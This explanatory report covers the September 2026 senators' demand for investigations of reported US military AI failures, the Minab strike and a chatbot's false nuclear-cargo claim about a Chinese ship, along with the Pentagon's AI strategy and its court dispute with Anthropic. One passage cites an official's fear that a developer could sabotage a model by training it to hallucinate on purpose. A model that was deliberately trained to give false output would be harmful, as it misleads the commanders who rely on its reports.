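# The September 2026 Senate demand for an investigation of US military AI failures

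## The senators' letter and the argument it makes

In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the heads of the Pentagon and US intelligence about two reported failures of artificial intelligence in military operations. They wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to both cases. An inspector general is an independent official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress.

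Both cases come from the US war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That day, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, and reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Unnamed sources told reporters that US planners worked from outdated intelligence about the site, and the senators cite reports that an AI targeting platform relied on such data.

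The other case is an intelligence report from that spring that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources said that the claim was false, that an analyst had taken it from a chatbot, and that armed teams were getting ready to board the ship when officials noticed the error.

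### Two kinds of error

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. A chatbot generates its answer piece by piece, based on its training and the documents it has been given. This process can produce a fluent, confident answer even when nothing in the documents supports it.

A stale-data error is a wrong result caused by an outdated record, even if the software works as designed. A navigation app makes one when it routes a driver over a bridge that the city tore down last year. A targeting program would make one if it displayed a building as part of a military base because its database still listed it that way.

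Hallucinations and stale data require different checks. To catch a hallucination, an analyst looks in the sources for a line that supports the claim, and rejects the claim if there is none. This check doesn't catch stale data, because the output matches the record. Someone has to compare the record with current conditions, for instance by using a recent satellite photograph. A better model may hallucinate less, and requiring a source for every claim would expose many of the remaining hallucinations. But an outdated record stays wrong until a person or program checks it against newer evidence and corrects it.

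Neither label is certain yet. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's detailed Romanian account of the CNN story, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear cargo or misread an ambiguous entry. At Minab, the use of outdated intelligence is better attested than the role of AI. Sources who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, Air Force Times recounts, but whether an AI system contributed to the error is in dispute.

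### Who wrote to whom, and when

Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Reed is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the Appropriations subcommittee that handles the defense budget. They lead their party's oversight of intelligence, the military and defense spending, but none of them chairs a committee, so none can open a committee investigation on his own.

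Coons had already signed a letter on March 27 to Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee (Capitol Releases). The signers asked for a bipartisan investigation of the Minab strike that would end in a report and a public hearing (Office of Senator Warnock, 2026). Unlike that request, an appeal to the inspectors general does not need a chairman's consent.

The September letter went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees US intelligence agencies. The ship case falls partly under each man because a military headquarters, Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, distributed the report, and the chatbot drew partly on intercepted communications from classified government databases.

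The senators finished their letter on the day CNN published its story, Friday, September 18, or the day after. The letter cites the story, and by early afternoon on Saturday, Washington time, a Turkish news site had quoted from the letter and listed its main demands in Kalaycı's *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (2026). A few hours later, the Azerbaijani agency Report said in *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) that CNN had obtained a copy. Reed's office issued a news release on Monday, September 21, which Targeted News Service carried as "Reed, Warner & Coons Seek Investigation into Faulty AI-Assisted Intelligence & Operations". The fullest quotations in English appeared that night in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

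### What the senators asked for

They made three requests:

- Hegseth and Clayton should give the relevant inspectors general unrestricted access to both of the year's reported cases.
- The access should extend to any other cases that the government has not yet made public.
- The inspectors general should investigate immediately, with greater openness about what they find, because errors like these affect the public's trust in intelligence and in combat missions.

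The senators want facts first, and they want more of them made public than usual. Their requests would not pause the military's use of AI or withdraw any tool.

The request to search for undisclosed cases is worded in a way that could miss some, though. In the accounts by IANS and Kalaycı, the senators refer to failures in AI-enabled targeting. The ship report was an intelligence product that a chatbot had helped to write, and it counts as targeting only loosely, because forces were about to act on it. An inspector who read the request narrowly could leave out false chatbot reports that misled an analyst or a commander without leading to an operation. Such reports may well be more common, and counting them would help most in judging how often the problem occurs.

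### The argument

In short, the senators reason as follows:

1. Errors that involve AI have reached real military operations.
2. The errors are not isolated.
3. The agencies have put speed and "experimentation" ahead of governance.
4. The next such error could set off a clash with a nuclear-armed state.
5. Inspectors general should therefore investigate now.

The senators also write that repeated errors would weaken confidence in US intelligence among Americans and among foreign partners, who have to decide whether to rely on it.

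### Did AI errors reach real operations?

The senators' account of the two incidents comes entirely from press reports based on anonymous sources. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that four sources described the ship episode to CNN. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. The senators offered no operational details of their own, and IANS observed that the material they released does not independently establish the failures.

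A news story that relies on unnamed sources is a thin basis for asking two senior officials to open classified files. Such sources can have a grievance or know only part of what happened. The most alarming claim in the coverage, that the false report "almost started a war", is one person's judgment. The senators also sent their letter within a day or so of publication, which left little time for anyone to check the story.

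The senators worded their letter with some care, however, referring to "public reports", a "potential AI-hallucination" and "potential mistakes". They demand an investigation, and a credible allegation is enough to start one, since its purpose is to find out whether the allegation is true.

There is a recent precedent involving Hegseth himself. In March 2025, after the press reported that senior officials had discussed strikes on Yemen in a chat on the messaging app Signal, Reed and Wicker jointly asked for an inquiry (Shane, 2025, *Senators request inquiry into military secrets shared on Signal app*). The press reports led to official findings about eight months later, in December, when the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Hegseth had violated department policy and that his use of the app could have put troops at risk (Wyoming Public Media, 2025, *Senator Warner calls for Defense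 Secretary Hegseth's resignation after classified strike briefing*).

The comparison with the Signal affair makes the senators' case look slightly stronger than it is. In that affair, a magazine had printed the messages, so the inspector general began with the central document already public. No one has published the false ship report or the target file for the Minab school.

The Pentagon is partly responsible for critics' reliance on leaks in the Minab case. It has conducted an investigation, and in July senators asked for the complete, unredacted text. According to the Office of Senator Reed's *Reed, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Investigation of Deadly Iran School Strike*, the department had by then neither disclosed its findings nor held anyone accountable. As long as the Pentagon withholds its official account, the complaint that critics depend on unnamed sources carries less weight.

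### Do the errors form a pattern?

The letter's least well supported claim is that AI targeting software has "repeatedly generated spurious outputs" because its data were old or it hallucinated. The senators cite press accounts for this.

The limited evidence that such errors recur concerns chatbots. One of CNN's sources said the ship episode was not an isolated incident in the intelligence community since such tools began to spread through the government. In its summary, The Maritime Executive similarly wrote that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching them. But a chatbot that an analyst consults about a ship's manifest differs from a platform that helps choose and rank targets. The letter cites one case involving targeting platforms, Minab, and that case is contested. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly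 Iran school strike* cites people who put the fault on humans. Former military leaders told Semafor that the site in Minab would have been a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images, while the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

This leads to a sharper objection, that the senators have grouped two different failures under one name. If a chatbot made up a cargo, the remedy is to change how analysts use chatbots and who reads their reports before they go out. If a school stayed on a target list because a database was old, the database needs fixing, which might even require more software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report about the Minab investigation, names two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that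 did not exchange data, and adds that AI is supposed to close such gaps. On that reading, Minab supports adopting AI faster, the opposite of what the senators conclude.

The senators have a fair answer. They acknowledge the difference by naming both causes in their phrase about spurious outputs. But in both cases, according to press accounts, people with the power to act received incorrect information and started an operation without first verifying it. The ship report looked like any other intelligence report because the analyst had used AI a second time to put it into the standard format. At Minab there were grounds for doubt, since three sources cited by Kalaycı said that senior US commanders had disregarded warnings in critical databases. An investigator can ask the same questions about both cases: who relied on what information, what they knew about its source, and who was supposed to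 check it.

The request for undisclosed cases would also test the claim of a pattern, since an inspector with full access could count them. A low count would not defeat the argument, because either the strike on a school or the near-boarding of a Chinese ship would alone justify an inquiry.

Still, grouping the cases carries a risk for the senators. If an inspector general concludes that Minab was a record-keeping failure in which AI had no part, the department could present the whole complaint as mistaken, even though that finding would not affect the ship case.

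### Speed before governance

The senators accuse the agencies of having "prioritized acceleration of AI capability adoption and 'experimentation' over effective governance". The word "experimentation" refers to Hegseth's January announcement of the department's AI Acceleration Strategy, in which he promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" (quoted in TechRadar's *It almost started a war*). The senators say the strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles. They also object to the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, and compare the overall approach to the Silicon Valley motto "Move Fast and Break Things".

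The senators also cite the department's "harassment of a leading U.S. AI vendor". They don't name the company, but the description fits Anthropic, which the department designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the use of its models. This is weak evidence about the two incidents. The dispute the senators mention was over fully autonomous lethal operations, whereas in the ship case people read the report, planned the boarding and called it off. The dispute can, however, show how the department's leaders respond when someone asks for a restriction.

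Evidence of the same attitude also comes from outside the letter. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an independent office that examines whether new weapons and programs work. After a memo from Hegseth, it lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office also took its public reports offline, which a defense official justified by saying that adversaries could use AI tools to assemble a profile of US weaknesses from them. These measures were not aimed at AI in particular and had no known bearing on Minab or the ship, but they make it harder to believe that the department was building up its capacity to test new systems while it rushed to adopt them.

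The signers' record suggests that they do not oppose military AI altogether. The best evidence is a set of letters that Warner organized on March 25, 2026, in which he, Coons and four other Democrats wrote to OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. In the text that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published, they describe themselves as among Congress's "most vocal proponents" of modernizing national security with new technology. They grant that the strategy's emphasis on rapid adoption of commercial products is "a legitimate objective", but object that it is "conspicuously silent" on governance, which they take to include legal oversight and the testing and validation of systems.

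The questions to the companies, nine in all, show what sort of governance they have in mind. Among other things they wanted to know:

- which models each company had supplied to the department, and for which computing environments and classification levels;
- whether anyone had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight;
- whether the contract required a human "on the loop", that is, a person who supervises an autonomous system and can intervene;
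- what documentation, testing, auditing and performance monitoring the company insisted on for high-impact uses;
- when the company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use.

The last of the nine questions, by contrast, is one a supporter of the Pentagon could have written. In it, the senators ask whether a company's usage policy gives the company special means to second-guess or impede military decisions.

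Reed did not sign the March letters, but in June he and Coons introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act. The bill is meant to provide a framework to guide "the rapid adoption and use" of AI by the department while prioritizing safety and the rule of law (Office of Senator Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). All three signers have therefore publicly supported military AI with conditions.

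In *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), which announced the letters to the companies, the senators also acknowledge that Congress has ultimate responsibility for binding rules on military AI. This somewhat weakens the case against the Pentagon, because if the department moved ahead without adequate rules, lawmakers had also failed to write them.

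The senators have shown that the department's leaders value speed and describe rules as barriers, but not that this caused either error. The intelligence about the Minab site could have gone out of date well before Hegseth announced his strategy in January, and people can use a chatbot carelessly even in an agency with excellent rules. Haste could plausibly have led to the errors, but the evidence that would establish this is in the files the senators want the inspectors general to read.

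### The nuclear-armed adversary and the standard of no errors

The ship incident matters more to the argument than its harmless ending might suggest, because China has nuclear weapons. Accounts differ on how close it came to disaster. CNN's report, as relayed by ProTV, warned that any American operation against a Chinese ship could have turned into an armed conflict. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident and said a broader war could have followed in the wrong circumstances, but concluded that the error had only wasted resources because it was caught in time. In both accounts, the danger arose because nobody had checked a sentence in a report against its sources.

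To address this danger, the senators write that "strong tradecraft standards" should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Tradecraft standards are the professional rules for sourcing, reasoning and stating uncertainty in intelligence analysis. A disseminated product is a report formally sent to the officials and commanders who act on it.

Human analysts have never met such a standard. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Belgrade embassy of China, a nuclear-armed state, and killed three Chinese journalists. Intelligence officers, working without AI, had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have stopped the strike still listed the embassy at its old address. A rule that forbids every AI-generated error but tolerates human ones could push analysts back toward slower methods that are no more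 accurate. It could also encourage them to hide their use of AI, which would make errors harder to trace.

The senators could reply that they were stating an aim. They add that the standard matters most where a report may prompt military action against a nuclear-armed adversary, and dangerous work commonly requires stricter checks as the stakes rise. Much of what they want is also attainable if the standard is read as a rule about procedure. Although an agency cannot guarantee that its reports will never contain a false sentence, it can require a person to trace each claim from an AI model back to the underlying source before a report goes out. According to CNN, officials discovered the problem with the ship report by examining it more closely when aircraft were already in the air. The same check before dissemination would have taken very little effort.

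The procedural reading is also the only one an inspector general can use, because nobody can audit an agency against a standard of perfection. An inspector can establish whether a rule on checking existed and whether the analyst and the analyst's superiors followed it.

### Why now, and why without Republicans

The senators' demand for a public investigation of Hegseth's department, which included the word "immediate", suited an election campaign. They wrote about six and a half weeks before the midterms of November 3, 2026, when all three of their seats were on the ballot. AI had also become a partisan subject. Kalaycı describes Democrats stepping up their calls for regulation while President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that slowing down could make the United States lose its race with China.

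The signers' earlier record is the best reply. In February, Warner told Axios (*Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, 2026) that Congress needed to enact "strong, binding AI governance mechanisms" for national security. On March 9, nine days after the Minab strike, he, Reed, Coons and three other senior Democrats said in a statement from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) that they were "horrified" by the latest reports about the school. The letters to the AI companies, the request to Wicker and the RAIDA Act all followed before the summer. The September letter continues a campaign that was already half a year old. CNN's story, which appeared the day before the letter surfaced, explains the letter's date well enough.

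Besides, a political motive would not make the request a bad one. If the reports are false, an inspector general can clear the department.

The lack of a Republican signature is a more serious weakness. Wicker's name beside Reed's made it hard to dismiss the Signal inquiry as partisan, and the September letter lacks that protection. Republicans do share some of the underlying concern. The Republican-led House Armed Services Committee put a provision into its version of the 2027 defense bill that would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called this a "big change." Republicans seem more willing to agree on future rules than to investigate an administration of their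 own party.

The choice of inspectors general makes sense, and the Pentagon's inspector general had recently taken on a comparable task. In May it announced a review of the US strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. The review would examine whether the forces involved had followed the six phases of the military's standard targeting process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). An investigator could ask much the same question about Minab, and also ask at which phase, if any, software supplied or ranked the target.

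The answer would depend on what records exist. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that on October 29 the ranking members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations and on the retention of AI-related documents. If nobody kept the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, or a record of what the targeting software displayed before the strike, an inspector general with unrestricted access would still have to rely on what people remember.

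## The Pentagon's case for adopting AI quickly

The senators criticize the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran began. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department. In the memo, Hegseth tells commanders and agency heads to build an "AI-first" force. He describes military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins".

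### What Hegseth ordered

The Pentagon has assigned most of the work to seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a six-month deadline for a first demonstration.

- Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, for managing battles. Their work runs from planning a campaign to executing the kill chain, the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.
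- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into new weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence, in terms too general to show what it will produce.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading American models, at all classification levels.
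- Enterprise Agents does for office work roughly what Agent Network does for battle.

GenAI.mil has the widest reach. Lee (2026) reported for ABC News in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that more than 1.3 million people had used it by early May. Hegseth wants the newest models on military systems within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He reasons that models become "smarter and more robust every day", so a force that waits a year for approval gets a worse tool. If he is right, faster adoption would reduce some errors.

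He calls many of the department's internal rules "blockers", including those on data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and certification, and the authorization to operate, which is the security approval a program needs before it may run on a military network. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. An office that refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI officer has seven days to justify the refusal. He says officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

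Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's security approvals. This is easy to defend, because once one military service has approved a program's security, a second gains little by repeating the review. Testing is harder to call a barrier, because it is how the department learns whether a program works.

Hegseth writes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he doesn't define "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. In an office memo, it can also mean agreement among the offices concerned. He is therefore accepting either AI that sometimes misbehaves or decisions that not everyone has approved. He gives no estimate of the risks on either side to support his judgment.

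### Rivals, data and speed

The Pentagon's case for speed starts with competition from other countries. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 30, according to Lee, and he mentioned the pace of targeting as one area where AI gives an advantage. The public text of his memo refers to adversaries without naming any, but officials worry most about China. Wicker opened the April hearing by describing a high-stakes competition with Xi Jinping (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request*, 2026). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an Israeli account of the CNN story, also lists fear of falling behind China among the motives for the AI push.

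Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped design the current policy on military AI, gave ABC some evidence for this. He said that Russia has used lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that Chinese manufacturers are developing similar ones. But he also thought that the United States had better military AI, and that Russia fielded its systems faster because it cared less about civilian casualties and friendly fire. A supporter of the strategy can accept both points and still favor adopting AI quickly, because commercial models improve within months and an army gains little from better technology until it installs it.

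The second argument is that US drones, satellites and other sensors collect more intelligence than trained people can look at. According to Allen, a model in about 2019 could count the people in a drone photograph. A current one can also detect that none of them were there the day before, and identify their weapons and the range of the vehicle beside them. It can "almost write the first draft of the intelligence report", he said, for a human analyst to review. Without such help, a warning may sit in a database that nobody has time to read. The analyst in the ship case used a chatbot for much the same job, and the review failed.

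Officials also point to gains in targeting. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, software from the defense contractor Palantir that the US military uses to combine intelligence feeds and to plan and prioritize strikes. Some years ago, an Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to a July 2026 report from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the software "revolutionary" in a video described by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. He said that before Maven, people had to move each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

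Stanley also said, in a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose (2026), that the military had used AI in the war to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes, but many teams were working at once, so the rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a single target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command and runs US operations in the Middle East, made the same argument. He said in a March 11 video that AI tools turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" and let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Faster decisions protect troops by helping US forces destroy missile launchers before they can fire at a base. About 50,000 Americans were serving in and around the region, and an Iranian drone had already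 killed some of them in Kuwait. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent since the start of the war. Nobody has said how much of that decline came from AI, and more than 5,500 strikes would have reduced Iran's fire even with older planning tools.

### The promise that humans decide

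Officials have repeatedly denied that software chooses whom to kill. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in the same video, and at a Pentagon briefing on April 16 he repeated that "humans are always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Trump told Time magazine in early April, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it", and called it a decision for a president, "assuming he's competent". Fakti's *Trump* (2026), a Bulgarian report on the interview, noted that Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, had given a similar assurance in March.

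Hegseth was less direct at first. At the April hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked him several times whether a human would always be in the loop when the military used AI for lethal targeting. He answered that "we follow the law, and humans make decisions". When she pressed him again, he said, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

These statements are consistent, and nothing in the public accounts of Minab or the ship contradicts them. But they cover only the final decision. A person can approve every strike and still depend on software for the list of targets and the description of each building, and the statements don't show how well people in that position catch errors.

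The statements also describe what the military does now, without binding it later. Rosen cited Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over use of force". Allen told ABC that US policy does not forbid offensive autonomous weapons, but requires additional technical and procedural review for them. The department wrote the directive itself, and Hegseth's memo lets the Barrier Removal Board waive requirements that are not in statute, with no exception for the directive. Such a waiver is only a theoretical possibility, but it explains why Rosen wanted more than a promise to follow the law.

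### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

The senators' charge of "harassment" came out of an earlier dispute over who sets the limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

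The department started using Claude in March 2025 and demanded that September that it be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court filing by Anthropic summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In his January memo, Hegseth turned the demand into a general policy by ordering that "any lawful use" be written into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

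After the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. The company has called the question routine, but it alarmed Pentagon leaders, according to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael said on a podcast that he took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Fortune). Claude was then the only model approved for classified work. Michael feared that if a built-in restriction made it refuse a task during an operation, troops would be at risk with no substitute. He also worried that a rogue developer could sabotage the model, for example by training it to hallucinate on purpose.

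At the April hearing Hegseth compared Anthropic's terms to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". He was making the department's strongest argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain a defense secretary, but none of them chose the managers of a software company, who could change its terms of use between operations.

Anthropic said the Pentagon's proposed compromise wording would have let the department disregard the two safeguards "at will", Lee reports. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, resigned in March after her company made its own deal with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they got.

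The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their language suggests. Hegseth testified that keeping a human in the loop was "part of our terms of service anyway". If so, Anthropic's limit would have barely restricted the military in 2026. They disagreed over enforcement, because the Pentagon would not accept a supplier with the power to enforce the limit and Anthropic would not accept a limit that only the Pentagon could enforce.

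They also disagree about what the limits were. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Anthropic's filing, the company agreed to drop every restriction except the two. If the filing is accurate, Michael was describing terms Anthropic had already offered to give up.

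### The designation and the courts

On February 27, the day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The formal decision, on March 3, gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

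Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The statute before her covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, because it acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim."

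The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. It based its decision on a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does manipulate Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

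Both rulings on the meaning of "supply chain risk" can stand because the statutes differ, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. The courts disagree more deeply about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but the appeals court rejected the company's claim of retaliation.

The appeals court had shown its leaning in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. In a decision quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

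The senators wrote their letter between the two final rulings, when Lin's decision was the latest and supported their charge of "harassment". About a week later the Pentagon won the second ruling, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said "completely validates" the department's position. That is an overstatement, because the ruling was that Hegseth had the power to designate the company under one statute, and Lin's judgment about the other still stands.

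Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover, presumptively, every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), published by Law360, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the designation under the broader statute remained in force.

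The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after calling Claude's maker a risk, which is awkward for the Pentagon's case. Michael's explanation, that dependence on one supplier was exactly the danger, is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the designation, adds that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. But the usual way to reduce dependence on one supplier is to hire others, and that doesn't obviously require forbidding every contractor to use the first one in military work.

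On May 1, the department announced agreements with other suppliers to use their AI on classified systems, Lee reports. They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The stated purposes were to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions in combat. Michael had said in March that he wanted to give all suppliers "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". Having several suppliers protects the military if one refuses a task or goes offline, but it offers less protection against errors caused by outdated data, since seven models that use the same outdated record can all repeat the error.

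### The official reply, and whether fast is good enough

Neither the Pentagon nor the White House appears to have answered the senators' letter in public. The closest thing to a reply is a statement about CNN's ship story that an unnamed defense official gave to The Daily Beast, which printed it in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official neither confirmed nor denied the episode, and declined for security reasons to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations. The official said the department "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" and to the responsible integration of new technology.

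One of CNN's sources criticized the strategy by saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Speed helps a commander only if the information is right. When a false report moves quickly, it reaches armed teams sooner and leaves less time for someone to doubt it. Producing more reports makes this worse. Suppose that one report in a hundred contains a serious error, and that AI lets an office write ten times as many reports at the same error rate. The same reviewers then have ten times as many serious errors to find.

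The achievements that officials cite don't answer this objection, because they are counts of targets, staff and hours. Most of the measures Hegseth ordered don't answer it either, because they track how fast the department deploys AI, how long an operational cycle takes and how many people use the tools. He also asked for measures of "mission impact" and benchmarks of model "objectivity", which might capture some errors, but he didn't ask for a count of false outputs. The department can hardly consider such outputs a minor matter, since Michael feared relying on Claude partly because someone might train it to hallucinate.

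The department's best reply is in the memo. Slow methods fail too, and people can die because an analyst never read about a threat, just as they can because of a false report. Hegseth expects early failures and wants them to speed up learning. Operators would try a tool, report problems "within days not years" and receive a better version. Software companies improve their products this way, which is a serious argument for giving people tools before they are perfect.

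This approach works only where someone notices the failure and can tolerate it. A clerk who gets a wrong answer about a travel form can report it and try again. In the case of the Chinese ship, aircraft were already in the air when the correction came. In the statement, the official promised "rigorous verification" to cover such cases, but did not specify who does the verifying or whether it has to happen before a report goes out.

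## How a chatbot's error nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship

An analyst sent out a report on the ship, and armed teams were preparing to act on it before anyone checked its central claim against the underlying intelligence.

Everything publicly known about the episode comes from the CNN story that Lillis and Cohen published on September 18, so the many retellings count as one account. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) took its facts from CNN, as did Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

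### From the manifest to the aircraft

Special Operations Command Pacific had produced intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

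The analyst then used AI again, to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report spread through the military, which began planning to intercept the ship.

Fewer of CNN's sources supported the more dramatic parts of the story. All four described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air, according to the passages of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The same source said that the report "almost started a war" and called it "entirely false". The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits those two remarks to different people, which makes the claim that war was close look better supported than it is.

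Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive.

### What remains unknown

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and accounts differ on how it got the secret intercepts. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, which stays close to CNN's wording, says the chatbot drew on intercepts held by the government. The Indian Express says the analyst gave it the intercepts along with the public material. A chatbot that can search classified databases is almost certainly running on a government network. If the analyst instead pasted the intercepts into a public website, the military also had a serious leak.

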